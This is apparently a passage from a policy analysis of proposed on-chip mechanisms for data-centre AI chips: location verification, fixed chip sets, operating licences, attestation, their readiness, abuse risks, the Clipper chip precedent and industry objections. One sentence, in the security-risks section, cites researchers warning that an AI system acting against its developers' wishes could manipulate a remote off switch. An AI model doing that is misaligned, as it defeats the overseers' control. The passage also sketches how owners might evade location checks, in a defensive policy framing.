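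Schumacher wanted governments to start by asking which chips to cover, which systems they go into, what the policy is for, and who would pay. Only about 20 to 30 percent of the semiconductor market consists of chips that could in principle carry on-chip security features. Most of the rest, such as sensors and power components, lack the computing power and memory for them.

This is a good argument against requiring security features in all chips, but CNAS had proposed them only for data-centre AI chips, which are powerful processors. Schumacher mentions "secure and governable AI chips" only in passing and does not examine the CNAS plan.

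The paper is also weak on export controls. Schumacher argues that trusted chips are meant to protect buyers from compromised products, whereas export controls are meant to keep products from adversaries. On this view, nobody had proposed using trusted processors to improve compliance. But CNAS had proposed a security module for that purpose, and Schumacher acknowledges earlier in the paper a suggestion that trusted chips could help verify compliance.

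Schumacher makes a stronger point in asking how much certainty a policy needs, suggesting that an export-control agency might be satisfied with 95 percent compliance while a critical defence system might need more. CNAS had distinguished between buyers who might cheat openly, covertly or hardly at all, but it did not specify an acceptable failure rate in its main recommendations. Without one, officials could keep asking for better evidence while supporters kept insisting that an imperfect mechanism was good enough.

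In April 2024, the technical blog struct (2024) criticized the RAND and CNAS proposals more directly, comparing them to digital rights management, the technology companies use to restrict copying of films and games. In both cases, the seller tries to control a device that someone else owns.

### What had the government done by January 2025?

The table compares the main requests with the public record at the end of the Biden administration.

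| Request | Force | Government action by January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024: a NIST-led group to get mechanisms into all export-controlled data-centre AI chips | Executive order to agencies, with a mandate as a possible later result | No public order creating the group |
| CNAS, January 2024: better export access for companies that add security features | Incentive | No such commitment; BIS had raised a narrower exemption in October 2023 but did not adopt it |
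| RAND, January 2024: designs that could qualify chips for BIS's exemption | Technical support for an incentive | No exemption |
| Chaudhry and Klein, February 2024: consider requiring secure enclaves | Possible mandate for a security component | No requirement; BIS said in March 2024 that it planned no mandate for tracking or on-chip mechanisms |
| CNAS, February 2024: a chip registry and random inspections | Administrative controls without a new chip feature | Inventory reports and on-site reviews for approved foreign data centres, but no general registry |
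| Senate committee, July 2024: a feasibility report | Instruction to the Commerce Department in a committee report | No published feasibility report; the bill had stalled |
| CNAS, December 2024: a dedicated research programme | Public funding | No dedicated programme announced |
| CNAS, December 2024: easier licences for chips with location verification | Licence condition | BIS asked some data-centre applicants how they could verify location, but did not require a chip feature |
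| CNAS, December 2024: security standards suited to on-chip mechanisms | Voluntary standard | General NIST hardware standards, but none specifically for these mechanisms |

Officials declined to plan a mandate, but it would be an exaggeration to say that they rejected the think tanks' proposals. CNAS had not expected them to impose a mandate before more development and testing. The reporter probably had CNAS's report in mind, since Export Compliance Daily used the report's phrase "on-chip governance mechanisms" and cross-referenced an item numbered for 8 January 2024, the day CNAS published it. But the officials' quoted answers were about requiring the technology, and did not address the working group, the research or the incentives.

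Estevez and CNAS both thought that the technology had to be shown to work before anyone relied on it against determined smugglers. Estevez left that work to the supporters of a mandate, while CNAS wanted the government to fund some of it and give companies a reason to do the rest. If the government did neither, the evidence Estevez wanted would probably arrive slowly.

There is also little evidence that officials decided against a research programme. In December 2024, CNAS was still asking Natcast to announce one, which suggests that none existed, but it cited no refusal. Over the year, CNAS had addressed requests to the White House, NIST, DARPA, Natcast and several departments. BIS controlled export licences but could not direct most of these bodies, so no single agency may have been responsible for the proposals. DARPA did already have a programme on secure hardware and firmware, which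 CNAS suggested as a possible starting point.

BIS had the power to offer incentives, but its AI diffusion rule of January 2025 imposed new export restrictions without the exemption CNAS had wanted for chips with security features. The rule's question about ping times was closer to what CNAS wanted, but BIS had probably drafted it before the December paper, which came out only five weeks before the rule.

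Supporters continued to ask for preparatory work after the administration left office. O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, called for more research in May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act that same month, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to analyse the costs of chip security mechanisms, consult industry and security experts, and recommend technically feasible ones. The Senate committee had asked the same department for a feasibility report two years earlier.

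## Was the technology ready?

Estevez said in March 2024 that nobody had yet shown on-chip mechanisms to be workable. He was answering a question about both tracking where chips are and limiting what they can do. Location verification was much closer to being shown workable, because it needs mostly software and a network of servers. Fixed sets, operating licences and workload attestation depend on hardware that can resist tampering by its owner, and the AI chips on sale in 2024 were not built to do that.

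### Timing a chip's replies

The reporter had asked about tracking similar to GPS, a mature technology accurate to within about 3 to 100 metres. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains why GPS is poorly suited to export control. A GPS receiver calculates its own position from satellite signals, so its owner can make it report a false location by feeding it false signals. Researchers have done this with about $200 of equipment. The metal and radio interference in a data centre can also block the real signals.

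IAPS preferred to time the chip's replies to servers at known places. This gives a much vaguer location, with an error of somewhere between 10 and 1,000 km, but it is harder to fake because it relies on a physical limit. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). The signal has to reach the chip and come back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 km of distance:

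*D* = 100 × *T*

Here *T* is the round-trip time in milliseconds and *D* is the greatest possible distance in kilometres. A reply after 1 millisecond means the chip is within 100 km of the server.

Suppose a server in Singapore challenges the chip sold to the Malaysian data centre and gets a reply after 8 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 800 km of the server. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The regulator cannot tell from this check whether the chip is in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or Sumatra, but that matters little for a control aimed at China.

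A smuggler in Shenzhen could delay the reply, but this would only make the circle larger. Relaying the challenge through a computer in Malaysia would not help either, since that computer would have to wait for the chip in Shenzhen to answer. A private fibre line would avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet, but the signal still could not exceed the speed limit for fibre. Radio and satellite links carry signals faster, at close to 300,000 km a second, the speed of light in a vacuum. If a cautious regulator used that figure instead, the 8-millisecond reply would put the chip within 1,200 km, still far short of Shenzhen.

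IAPS distinguished checking whether a chip is outside a restricted country from the harder problem of locating a chip that could be anywhere. When the chip could be anywhere, its owner can shift the estimated position by delaying replies to some servers more than others. Someone who takes over a few of the servers can shift it more easily.

The main practical difficulty with the narrow version is that honest owners may fail the check because internet traffic often takes indirect routes. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. By the formula, a 356-millisecond reply puts the chip within 35,600 km, which could be anywhere on Earth. After trying out real reply times, IAPS thought the stricter limit based on the speed of light might fail honest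 chips quite often, perhaps more than half the time.

Putting servers closer to the data centres reduces these failures. IAPS estimated that several servers would probably be enough for a region such as Western Europe or South America, while parts of East Asia might need one for each large city. Chips near a border are the hardest to check. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a server in Gdansk would need a reply within 1 millisecond to rule out that a chip was in Kaliningrad. A regulator could tolerate many failed checks if each one led to a phone call or an inspection, but not if each one switched off the chip.

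The calculation also assumes that the secret key has never left the chip. Timing measures the distance to whatever device holds the key, so a decoy with a copy would pass every check, no matter how many servers take part or how carefully they measure. IAPS stated this assumption and left most of the problem to other researchers.

IAPS concluded that companies could soon add software-only location verification to chips, probably without new hardware, and that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It encouraged chip designers to try the method on chips at high risk of diversion, but it also listed questions that had to be resolved before such a system would be viable. In 2024, location verification was a promising design with some supporting network data, which was enough to justify a cheap trial but did not meet Estevez's standard for a mandate.

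### From prototype to product

Estimates of the time still needed shortened over the next two years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated tracking chips' locations by their reply times as highly feasible and put it two to four years away. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) include it among methods that would take about one year. They report that someone has built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing location verification based on communication delays with its own servers. Nvidia's version will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

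Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. That is well above IAPS's total from 2024, but small compared with the profits of the leading chipmakers. They rate the method's likely effectiveness as high and its maturity as "novel", meaning nobody yet uses it to verify compliance with export controls.

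They also point out that the method works only once a chip is running and connected in a data centre. Diverting a chip from a ship or a warehouse will not trigger a bad reading, although the regulator might eventually notice that an expected chip has never replied. Estevez's difficulties with shipping containers concern the chip's journey to the data centre, which location verification does not cover.

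Google already tracks the location of its in-house AI chips for security purposes, according to two sources who spoke to Reuters. Its experience shows that location reporting can work at scale. But Google owns both the chips and the buildings that house them, so it has no reason to falsify the reports, and its experience doesn't show that reporting would work if a chip's owner wanted to cheat.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not elaborate on whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America.

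Nvidia made a firmer commitment a year later, announcing on 30 November 2026 that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and let customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by BIS. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that called the wider compliance programme a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had deployed the tool "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" and that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

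A hundred thousand GPUs is roughly what one leading training run needs, so the software has moved beyond laboratory testing. But most of those customers presumably installed it because they wanted it. Nvidia has not explained in its announcement how the tool works out a chip's location or what would stop a dishonest owner from interfering with it. The new requirement also applies only to neoclouds, and a shell company that bought chips through a reseller might not count as one.

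### Is tracking "potentially infeasible"?

In March 2026, three months after Nvidia announced its software, the Semiconductor Industry Association objected to the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements. Technology and semiconductor trade associations also argued in a letter that the technology needed years of further review and had to be validated "at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, called this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at global scale without deploying it.

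The group also quoted Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop". This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that tracking might be impossible, though it does not mean that a finished product existed.

Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing", but that when technical safeguards came up, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". MIT Technology Review published his account on 12 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

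Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and was recalling private conversations, so his account is not strong evidence on its own, but it fits what Nvidia has since announced. It is less clear exactly what the company thought it could do. Newsroom America explains that the bill would accept attestations by the company as well as inspections. Nvidia could provide either without solving any chip design problem. The trade association also represents other chipmakers, whose products may be further from compliance.

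Much of the disagreement is about how secure a location check has to be. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* supports the bill and dismisses Nvidia's objections, but it concedes that location checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would probably need significant further research. It still argues for acting now, because a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. Avellar and Grunewald similarly argue that a check is useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if some people still get away with it.

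The bill would require location techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. The industry's objection looks weak against that standard. It would be much stronger if Congress wanted a check that a government laboratory could not defeat.

The alternatives to chip features, such as site visits, are not foolproof either. In 2026 prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald write that the men allegedly set up non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial numbers, for inspectors to find. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. A signed reply from the chip would have been harder to fake. If officials in 2024 required near certainty from location verification, they held it to a higher standard than the site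 visits they relied on.

Estevez may still have been right about the technology in March 2024. Nvidia did not announce its software until 21 months later, and the H100 prototype was rudimentary. But most of the missing work was engineering that a large company could do fairly quickly once it had a reason to.

### Fixed sets and slow links

BIS's October 2023 example of a fixed set capped the connection between its 256 chips and anything outside the set at 1 gigabyte a second.

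Developers usually train a model across several groups of chips by giving each group a copy of the model and a different portion of the data. At each step, every group computes a proposed change to each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The groups must combine these changes before they can start the next step. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at 2 bytes for each change, that means sending 140 GB. This takes 140 seconds at 1 GB a second, or about 3 seconds over a fast connection of 50 GB a second.

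The size of the slowdown depends on how long the groups spend calculating between exchanges. If a step requires 10 seconds of calculation, it takes about 13 seconds in total with the fast connection and 150 with the slow one. Training would then run nearly 12 times slower, which few developers would accept.

If the cap applied to each chip separately, the 256 chips in a set could each send a small share of the 140 GB at the same time. The exchange would take a little over half a second, and training would slow by only about 5 percent. Anyone writing a mandate would therefore have to choose carefully between a cap per chip and a cap per set, and would have to reconsider the set size of 256 each time manufacturers released a faster chip.

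Training methods that communicate less often are a bigger problem for the idea. Each group can train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before combining the results. With 500 steps of 10 seconds each, the groups train for 5,000 seconds and then spend 140 seconds on the exchange, so the slow connection adds less than 3 percent to the training time. Developers can also compress the changes to the model so there is less to send.

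With these methods, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the final model may be worse or need more training. Someone with enough smuggled sets and few other options might still accept that. Ansari lists distributed training among the principal threats to all governance that relies on controlling computing power. It threatens fixed sets directly, because a manufacturer would have to build the limit into the chip years before anyone knew how developers would be training models when the chip was in use.

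Maintenance would be manageable but awkward. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45 percent a year needed physical replacement. At that rate, a set of 256 would lose about one chip a year. A company with 100,000 chips would need about 450 authorised replacements a year, and each replacement would be a chance to slip an extra chip into a set.

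The fixed-set mechanism, which BIS had chosen as its example, was one of the furthest from being ready. In 2024 it needed secure hardware that did not yet exist, and its effect on training was already in doubt for reasons that better hardware would not have resolved.

### Licences and statements about workloads

An operating licence that covers a fixed amount of computation needs a reliable meter on the chip. In an April 2026 survey, Ansari sorted 20 hardware-level mechanisms into four grades of readiness: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. Ansari placed on-chip metering in the "requires research and development" grade, which covers ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Where published assessments disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious one, so this grade may slightly understate how ready metering was.

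Ansari compares three designs for a meter. The cheapest would adapt the H100's existing counters, which record operations, memory use and traffic between chips. Engineers added these counters to find faults, and firmware can access them, so a determined owner might be able to alter the readings.

Another design, from Petrie, would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which could stop essential circuits from working without a valid licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. The extra silicon is therefore not much of an obstacle, but the blocks would have no single protective barrier around them.

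The last design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything going in and out of the AI chip. Engineers would have to protect only this processor, but it would be a single point of failure. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the monitoring would slow the chip down.

Petrie hoped that a firmware update could add a rough form of licensing to existing chips within a year. This depends on rollback protection, which prevents an owner from reinstalling older firmware without the licence check. The H100 appears to have this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that it is probably not secure enough and that new chips could be needed. A quick licensing scheme might therefore have stopped careless or law-abiding owners but not the smugglers it was meant to stop.

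Remote attestation was partly ready. Advanced AI chips can already prove their identity with a unique key, which location verification uses. Proving what a chip has computed is much harder. Ansari places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms, along with metering and hardware-enforced limits.

A simpler way to recognise AI training is to look at a data centre's patterns of power use and network traffic. Software trained to do this identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. But the owners in those tests were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an owner who disguises the work. A regulator could use it to confirm a company's honest report, but not to catch a false one.

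### Chips in hostile hands

Fixed sets, licences and workload attestation share a weakness in tamper resistance. Phones and bank cards face attackers too, but the attacker usually has one stolen device and limited time. The rightful owner can report the loss, and the manufacturer can issue a fix when someone finds a flaw.

A government trying to defeat the controls on AI chips it has obtained for its own use can buy hundreds of identical chips and destroy most of them while learning how they work. It has specialised laboratories, no deadline and no need to worry about a fine. It can also keep the chips off the internet so that they never receive the manufacturer's fixes. If its engineers find a flaw in the design, they may be able to exploit it on every chip of that model, and the manufacturer cannot change hardware it has already sold.

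If each chip has its own key, an attacker who extracts one must repeat the work for every other chip, though extraction might become routine with practice. IAPS thought that "exceptionally secure" software or hardware was needed against companies that cheat in secret, and "provably secure" protection against states that do not mind being caught. A complicated commercial chip is extremely hard to make provably secure.

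Ansari argues that governments should aim for evidence of tampering rather than try to prevent it. In nuclear inspections, for example, seals and cameras do not physically stop a country from moving material, but they make it hard to do so unnoticed. This standard is sensible for a data centre in Malaysia, where an inspector can visit and look for signs of interference. It does not help much once a chip has reached a military laboratory in China, which no American inspector will visit.

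The mechanisms differed so much in readiness because only some of them have to keep working after a chip goes missing. Location verification only has to reveal the loss. A fixed set or an operating licence is meant to keep restricting the chip afterwards, when its new owner can attack it unobserved and with no time limit.

New hardware would also have taken years to have much effect. Designers settle a chip's circuits well before production, and older chips stay in use for years after new ones are released. Ansari repeats CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years for development and adds another four years for the feature to become widespread enough to matter. If companies had begun in January 2024, they would have reached that point between mid-2029 and the beginning of 2032. A firmware update could have reached existing chips much sooner, but only if the owner installed it and the chip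 already had a root of trust good enough to support it.

These delays are also a reason not to wait. Ansari warns that hardware governance is practical only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and that this period may not last much longer than the development work. On this argument, the technology's immaturity justified not imposing a mandate in 2024, but it did not justify leaving the research to others.

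### Where the immaturity argument held

The argument that the technology was not ready was sound in 2024 for fixed sets, operating licences and workload attestation, and it still is for strong versions of them. A mandate would have required companies to install features that nobody had built and tested against hostile owners. The Chip Security Act makes a similar distinction. Its draft would require some form of location check fairly soon but, as CSIS notes, postpones slowing chips down and collecting detailed data from them until after a feasibility study.

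The technology's immaturity justified delaying country-level location verification by perhaps a year or two. In March 2024, officials had no finished product to point to and could reasonably have refused to require verification on every chip. But immaturity was not a good reason to rule out a trial, or a licence condition for a few high-risk buyers, because the method was cheap and a failed check would have done little harm. By December 2026, Nvidia was requiring some customers to use its own tracking tool, so officials could no longer convincingly reject a basic check as untested. They could still fairly object that its security against a state was untested.

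Newsroom America reports that Foster told MIT Technology Review he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, one that goes beyond location. Advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, and someone would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect. Those requirements would involve solving the metering and tamper-resistance problems that the current bill mostly avoids.

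## Would a mandate have created new security risks?

If a chip needs a licence to run, whoever controls the licences can stop the chip. Critics of on-chip mechanisms have warned that hackers could take over this power or that a government could abuse it. No official appears to have publicly cited this risk in 2023 or 2024 as a reason against a mandate, so its role in the decision is inferred. The objection is much stronger against operating licences than against location verification, because a chip that only answers a signal keeps working whatever the answer shows.

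### Who could abuse which mechanism?

An outsider might take control of a function that disables chips. Operating licences carry this risk because someone who hacked the issuer could block renewals for thousands of chips at once. Adjustable limits on how many chips may connect also carry it, because a hacker could lower the limit and break up a working cluster. If the set of chips that may connect is permanently fixed, a hacker has no remote setting to change. Location verification and remote attestation only send out information, but they would carry the same risk if a failed check automatically stopped the chip.

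In February 2024, six weeks before the BIS news conference, Sastry and colleagues warned that attackers, or even an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, could manipulate a remote off switch. They thought this could cause large financial losses and, in some situations, endanger lives. In their view, remote enforcement might be justified only for a narrow set of uses, and only if the expected harm from AI was extremely high. Their warning deserves weight because their paper generally favours governing AI through hardware.

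The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* likewise argues that a flaw in a location check could reveal where military and government chips are, or let attackers disable them. Either is possible, since any added firmware can contain bugs. But a timed reply reveals only a chip's rough region, and code that only signs replies gives attackers little to exploit. Thieves would probably be more interested in the regulator's records, which would link each chip to an owner.

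A thief who copied a licence issuer's private key could sign valid licences for smuggled chips. Honest owners would notice nothing at first, but officials would have to stop chips from accepting the stolen key, and a chip that recognised no other key could then never renew its licence. Manufacturers could avoid this by building in a spare key.

With location verification and attestation, the most valuable central secret is the key that certifies a chip as genuine. A thief could use it to create fake chip identities that appeared to be in Malaysia while the real chips ran in China, which would defeat enforcement without interrupting anyone's work. The key that signs firmware is even more dangerous, because a thief could use it to pass off malicious code as an official update. Manufacturers already hold such keys and would do so without a mandate.

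The government or the manufacturer might also misuse its legal powers, and better computer security would not prevent that. An administration could let an ally's licences lapse during a trade dispute, or a manufacturer could delay renewals to push customers towards a newer chip. The risk with attestation is surveillance. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use carelessly designed mechanisms to watch their citizens and suppress legitimate activity. Sastry and colleagues wanted legal limits on what regulators could control and ask for, backed by judicial review, internal inspectors and protection for whistleblowers.

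An export licence condition would have placed these risks mainly on foreign data centres, while a mandate for every chip would have extended them to American hospitals, utilities and military systems. Keeping an installed mechanism in reserve, as CNAS suggested, would avoid the daily dependence on an issuer, but an attacker might still switch it on.

### A hospital waiting for its licences

Suppose a hospital network uses 100 AI chips to screen scans for strokes. Each chip has a 30-day licence, and the expiry dates are spread evenly over the month. The issuer's server fails for ten days. Each chip checks its own licence, so chips with current licences keep working, but 33 have stopped by the end of the outage. If the hospital had installed all its chips on the same day, it could lose all 100 at once.

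A licence for a fixed amount of computation could be worse, since it runs out fastest when the chips are busiest. A power utility that uses the chips to forecast demand might use up its licence fastest during a heatwave.

Attackers who took over the licensing server could do more selective damage. They could renew everyone's licences except a hospital's and demand a ransom, and the hospital might not find out until its chips began shutting down.

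A 14-day grace period would keep every chip running through the ten-day outage and give the hospital two weeks to notice an attack and get help. However, a smuggled chip could also run for up to 44 days after its last renewal instead of 30. For the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case, the extra time would total 33,600 chip-days of computing.

Another safeguard is to have several independent keyholders, say five, any three of whom can renew a licence. If each is offline 1 percent of the time, for unrelated reasons, at least three will be offline together only about 0.001 percent of the time. A thief would need three keys to forge a licence, and an attacker would have to block three keyholders to cut off the hospital. Requiring all five signatures would make forgery harder, but it would block renewals nearly 5 percent of the time, because at least one keyholder would be offline. If all five ran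 the same faulty software, they might fail together.

Sharing the keys would weaken enforcement because American officials would no longer have the final say. If BIS held one of the five keys, three other keyholders could renew a chip that BIS believed had been smuggled. Sastry and colleagues compare shared control over large training runs to the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person. They also warn that shared control can give each participant a veto, and that participants may need to see sensitive information before deciding.

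The chip could also slow down instead of stopping when its licence expires. At 20 percent of normal speed, the 33 expired chips would do the work of between six and seven, leaving the hospital with about 74 percent of its capacity. If all 100 expired together, it would keep 20 percent, which might be enough for emergency scans. Slower chips would help less with a task that has a strict deadline. If the utility used its chips to react to grid faults, a slow answer might be useless.

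Slower chips are also still useful to a smuggler. The 2,400 slower chips would do as much work as 480 licensed ones, and a buyer with enough money could make up for the lower speed by buying five times as many.

Officials could give hospitals and utilities permanent licences, but smugglers would then have a reason to pose as hospitals. They could also combine the other safeguards, so that a chip would slow down two weeks after its licence expired and any three of five keyholders could renew the licence. Hospitals would then be fairly safe, but the licences would hinder smuggling more than they would shut off smuggled chips. Choosing the settings would take testing, which was a good reason not to require operating licences on every chip in 2024.

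### The Clipper chip

Critics often cite the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in April 1993. It encrypted phone calls so that outsiders could not listen but investigators with legal authority could. Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government designed the chip in a hurry after learning that AT&T planned to sell a phone encryption device that would have defeated wiretaps.

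Each Clipper chip had its own permanent key, and the government kept a copy. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key to encrypt the conversation. The chip encrypted this temporary key with its permanent one and sent the result with its serial number. An investigator who intercepted the call could read the serial number, request the government's copy of the permanent key, and use it to recover the temporary key and decrypt the call.

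The government split its copy of the key into two parts, neither of which was any use alone. *Key Escrowing Today* explains that NIST held one part and the Treasury Department held the other. Dorothy Denning, one of the programme's outside reviewers, wrote the article with Miles Smid, who managed the programme. It describes many safeguards against dishonest insiders, such as barring the people who programmed the chips from also acting as keyholders or law enforcement officers. But both keyholders belonged to the US government, so splitting the key did little for people who distrusted the government itself.

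In 1994 Blaze found a flaw in how the receiving chip checked that the caller had sent the data investigators needed. The chip used a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random data until some of it passed. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but the government could not decrypt it. Denning and Smid estimated that this would take about 42 minutes, which they considered too slow for phone calls but possibly practical for email.

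By Blaze's own account, the flaw in Clipper let users evade the back door and did not help outsiders listen to anyone. This contradicts the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's statement that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". Clipper's best-known failure is therefore a precedent for owners evading an on-chip mechanism, but a poor one for hackers taking it over.

Other objections to Clipper apply better to on-chip mechanisms. Blaze thought the scheme would have failed even without the flaw, partly because a growing database of users' keys would have been a very attractive target. A licence issuer's private key would also attract thieves. The government also used export policy to promote Clipper. Strong encryption normally needed a special export licence, but companies would be able to export Clipper products much more freely. The exemption BIS offered in October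 2023 was a similar incentive, but this approach did not work well for Clipper. AT&T was the only company to build a full product around it, and the government had to promise to buy a large number of units.

Clipper was a worse idea than an operating licence in two respects. A stolen Clipper key could have exposed private conversations, whereas the theft of a licence key would not by itself reveal any of the owner's data. Clipper also required special hardware for encryption, which cheap software could increasingly do, while no software can replace an AI chip.

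If the government had lost all its Clipper keys, investigators could no longer have decrypted calls, but people's phones would have kept working. An operating licence is riskier in this respect, because the owner's equipment can stop working if the office issuing the licences fails. Clipper was also a voluntary standard, so it is not a precedent for requiring a feature on every chip.

### Nvidia's objection and the reply

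Nvidia used the Clipper comparison in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. The statement argues that a built-in off switch would be a "gift to hackers", create a single point of failure and damage trust in American technology. It compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case he decides the owner should not be driving.

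The company also had a commercial reason to make the statement. According to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), a Chinese regulator had recently summoned it over alleged security risks in its AI chips. The statement came more than a year after BIS declined to plan a mandate, so it cannot have influenced that decision.

Nvidia lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and game consoles among the products that use its GPUs. A mandate would have covered only a small part of this market. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of the high-end chips produced in 2022. A rule for data-centre chips would not have required an off switch in game consoles, though hospitals and utilities may well use these chips.

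Nvidia has a stronger argument when it distinguishes an off switch from the feature that lets people find or erase a lost phone. The phone's owner chooses to use that feature and controls it, whereas an operating licence is meant to work even when the chip's owner objects. Nvidia also complains about controls that operate without the user's "knowledge and consent". Buyers would know about a legally required mechanism, but they could not refuse it and still buy the chip.

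CNAS argued in January 2024 that on-chip governance did not need secret monitoring or insecure back doors, and that leading chips already contained much of the necessary technology. In December it pointed out that Nvidia's newest data-centre GPUs had firmware checks and rollback protection. CNAS also noted that some chip companies sold operating licences that let them switch off certain features remotely.

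This is a good answer to the claim that every root of trust is a back door, but it does not show that a compulsory licence would be safe. If Nvidia lost its firmware-signing servers, its existing GPUs could keep running on their current firmware, but chips that needed a new licence every month would stop working if the servers issuing those licences were lost.

CNAS said that it did not want the power to shut down a chip at will, and that offline licensing did not imply such a power. An issuer could do nothing to a chip before its licence expired, but it could stop the chip within a month by refusing to renew a 30-day licence.

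CNAS counted forced updates as a benefit of licensing, because owners would have to install security fixes. Hospitals might disagree, since they would have less freedom to test an update before relying on it.

Supporters have a better answer to concerns about surveillance, because remote attestation need not reveal the model or its data. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a regulator might need only a yes or no on whether the owner had followed the rules. They compare this to methods that let nuclear inspectors confirm facts about a warhead without learning its secrets. Such a design could protect trade secrets and personal data, but the hospital's chips could still stop even if the issuer knew nothing about its patients.

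Owners would also have to trust that the chip contained only the mechanism they had been told about. *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, found very few publicly confirmed cases of hidden back doors in chips, but says this may be partly because good ones are hard to detect. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single method of checking how a chip was made gives enough protection.

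Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recommend open designs, international review and detailed tests on a random sample of devices. If a factory slipped in 1,000 tampered devices and inspectors tested one device in every thousand, the chance that they would test at least one of the tampered ones is

1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63%

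Aarne and Petrie also consider having rival groups of countries build protective parts for each other's chips. They think this could work for a tamper-resistant enclosure but probably not for the processor that handles licences, because one side could plant a flaw and later use it to restrict the other side's chips. Foreign buyers could likewise worry that a licensing mechanism designed under American rules contains such a flaw.

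### What officials feared

In its October 2023 request for comments, BIS expressed a security concern about owners getting around a built-in limit, but it did not mention outsiders taking control of one.

Estevez knew about the general danger. In his CSIS interview in January 2025, he called Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus software, a cyber risk because an adversary controlled a program with deep access to people's computers. He made the same point as part of his case against Chinese components in cars. But both examples involved foreign control of American machines, and American officials or companies would probably have controlled the licences for AI chips. His comments suggest that he would have taken the objection seriously, but they do not show that he had it in mind when he declined to plan a mandate.

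The risk that attackers could hijack an off switch applies to operating licences but hardly at all to location tracking. If this had been the officials' main concern in March 2024, they would have had good reason to treat the two proposals differently, but Export Compliance Daily reported that they gave the same answer to both.

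## Would a mandate have cost foreign sales, and did it need allies?

The American chip industry told BIS in January 2024 that on-chip mechanisms would discourage foreign customers from buying American chips. Ten weeks later, BIS officials said they planned no mandate. They did not mention lost sales then, so any effect of the industry's objection on their decision is an inference. The idea that a mandate had to wait for allies is also an inference.

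### The industry's warning

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) devoted three sentences of a 21-page comment to on-chip mechanisms. It said the cost of designing and installing them would do less harm than the loss of foreign sales. Foreign buyers, it argued, would worry about their privacy and about the US government monitoring how they used their chips, and this would have "yet another chilling effect" on purchases. Such surveillance would be harder with some mechanisms than with others, but companies could lose sales even if buyers' fears were mistaken.

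The association wrote "another" because it thought export controls were already having this effect. A foreign company that builds an American chip into a server may need US permission to resell the server, and it cannot be sure the rules will stay the same. According to the association, many foreign customers were choosing non-American parts even when no current rule affected them, which it called the "design-out" of American technology. The foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, made these customers more nervous. A chip that reported to someone in the United States would have given them another reason to avoid American parts.

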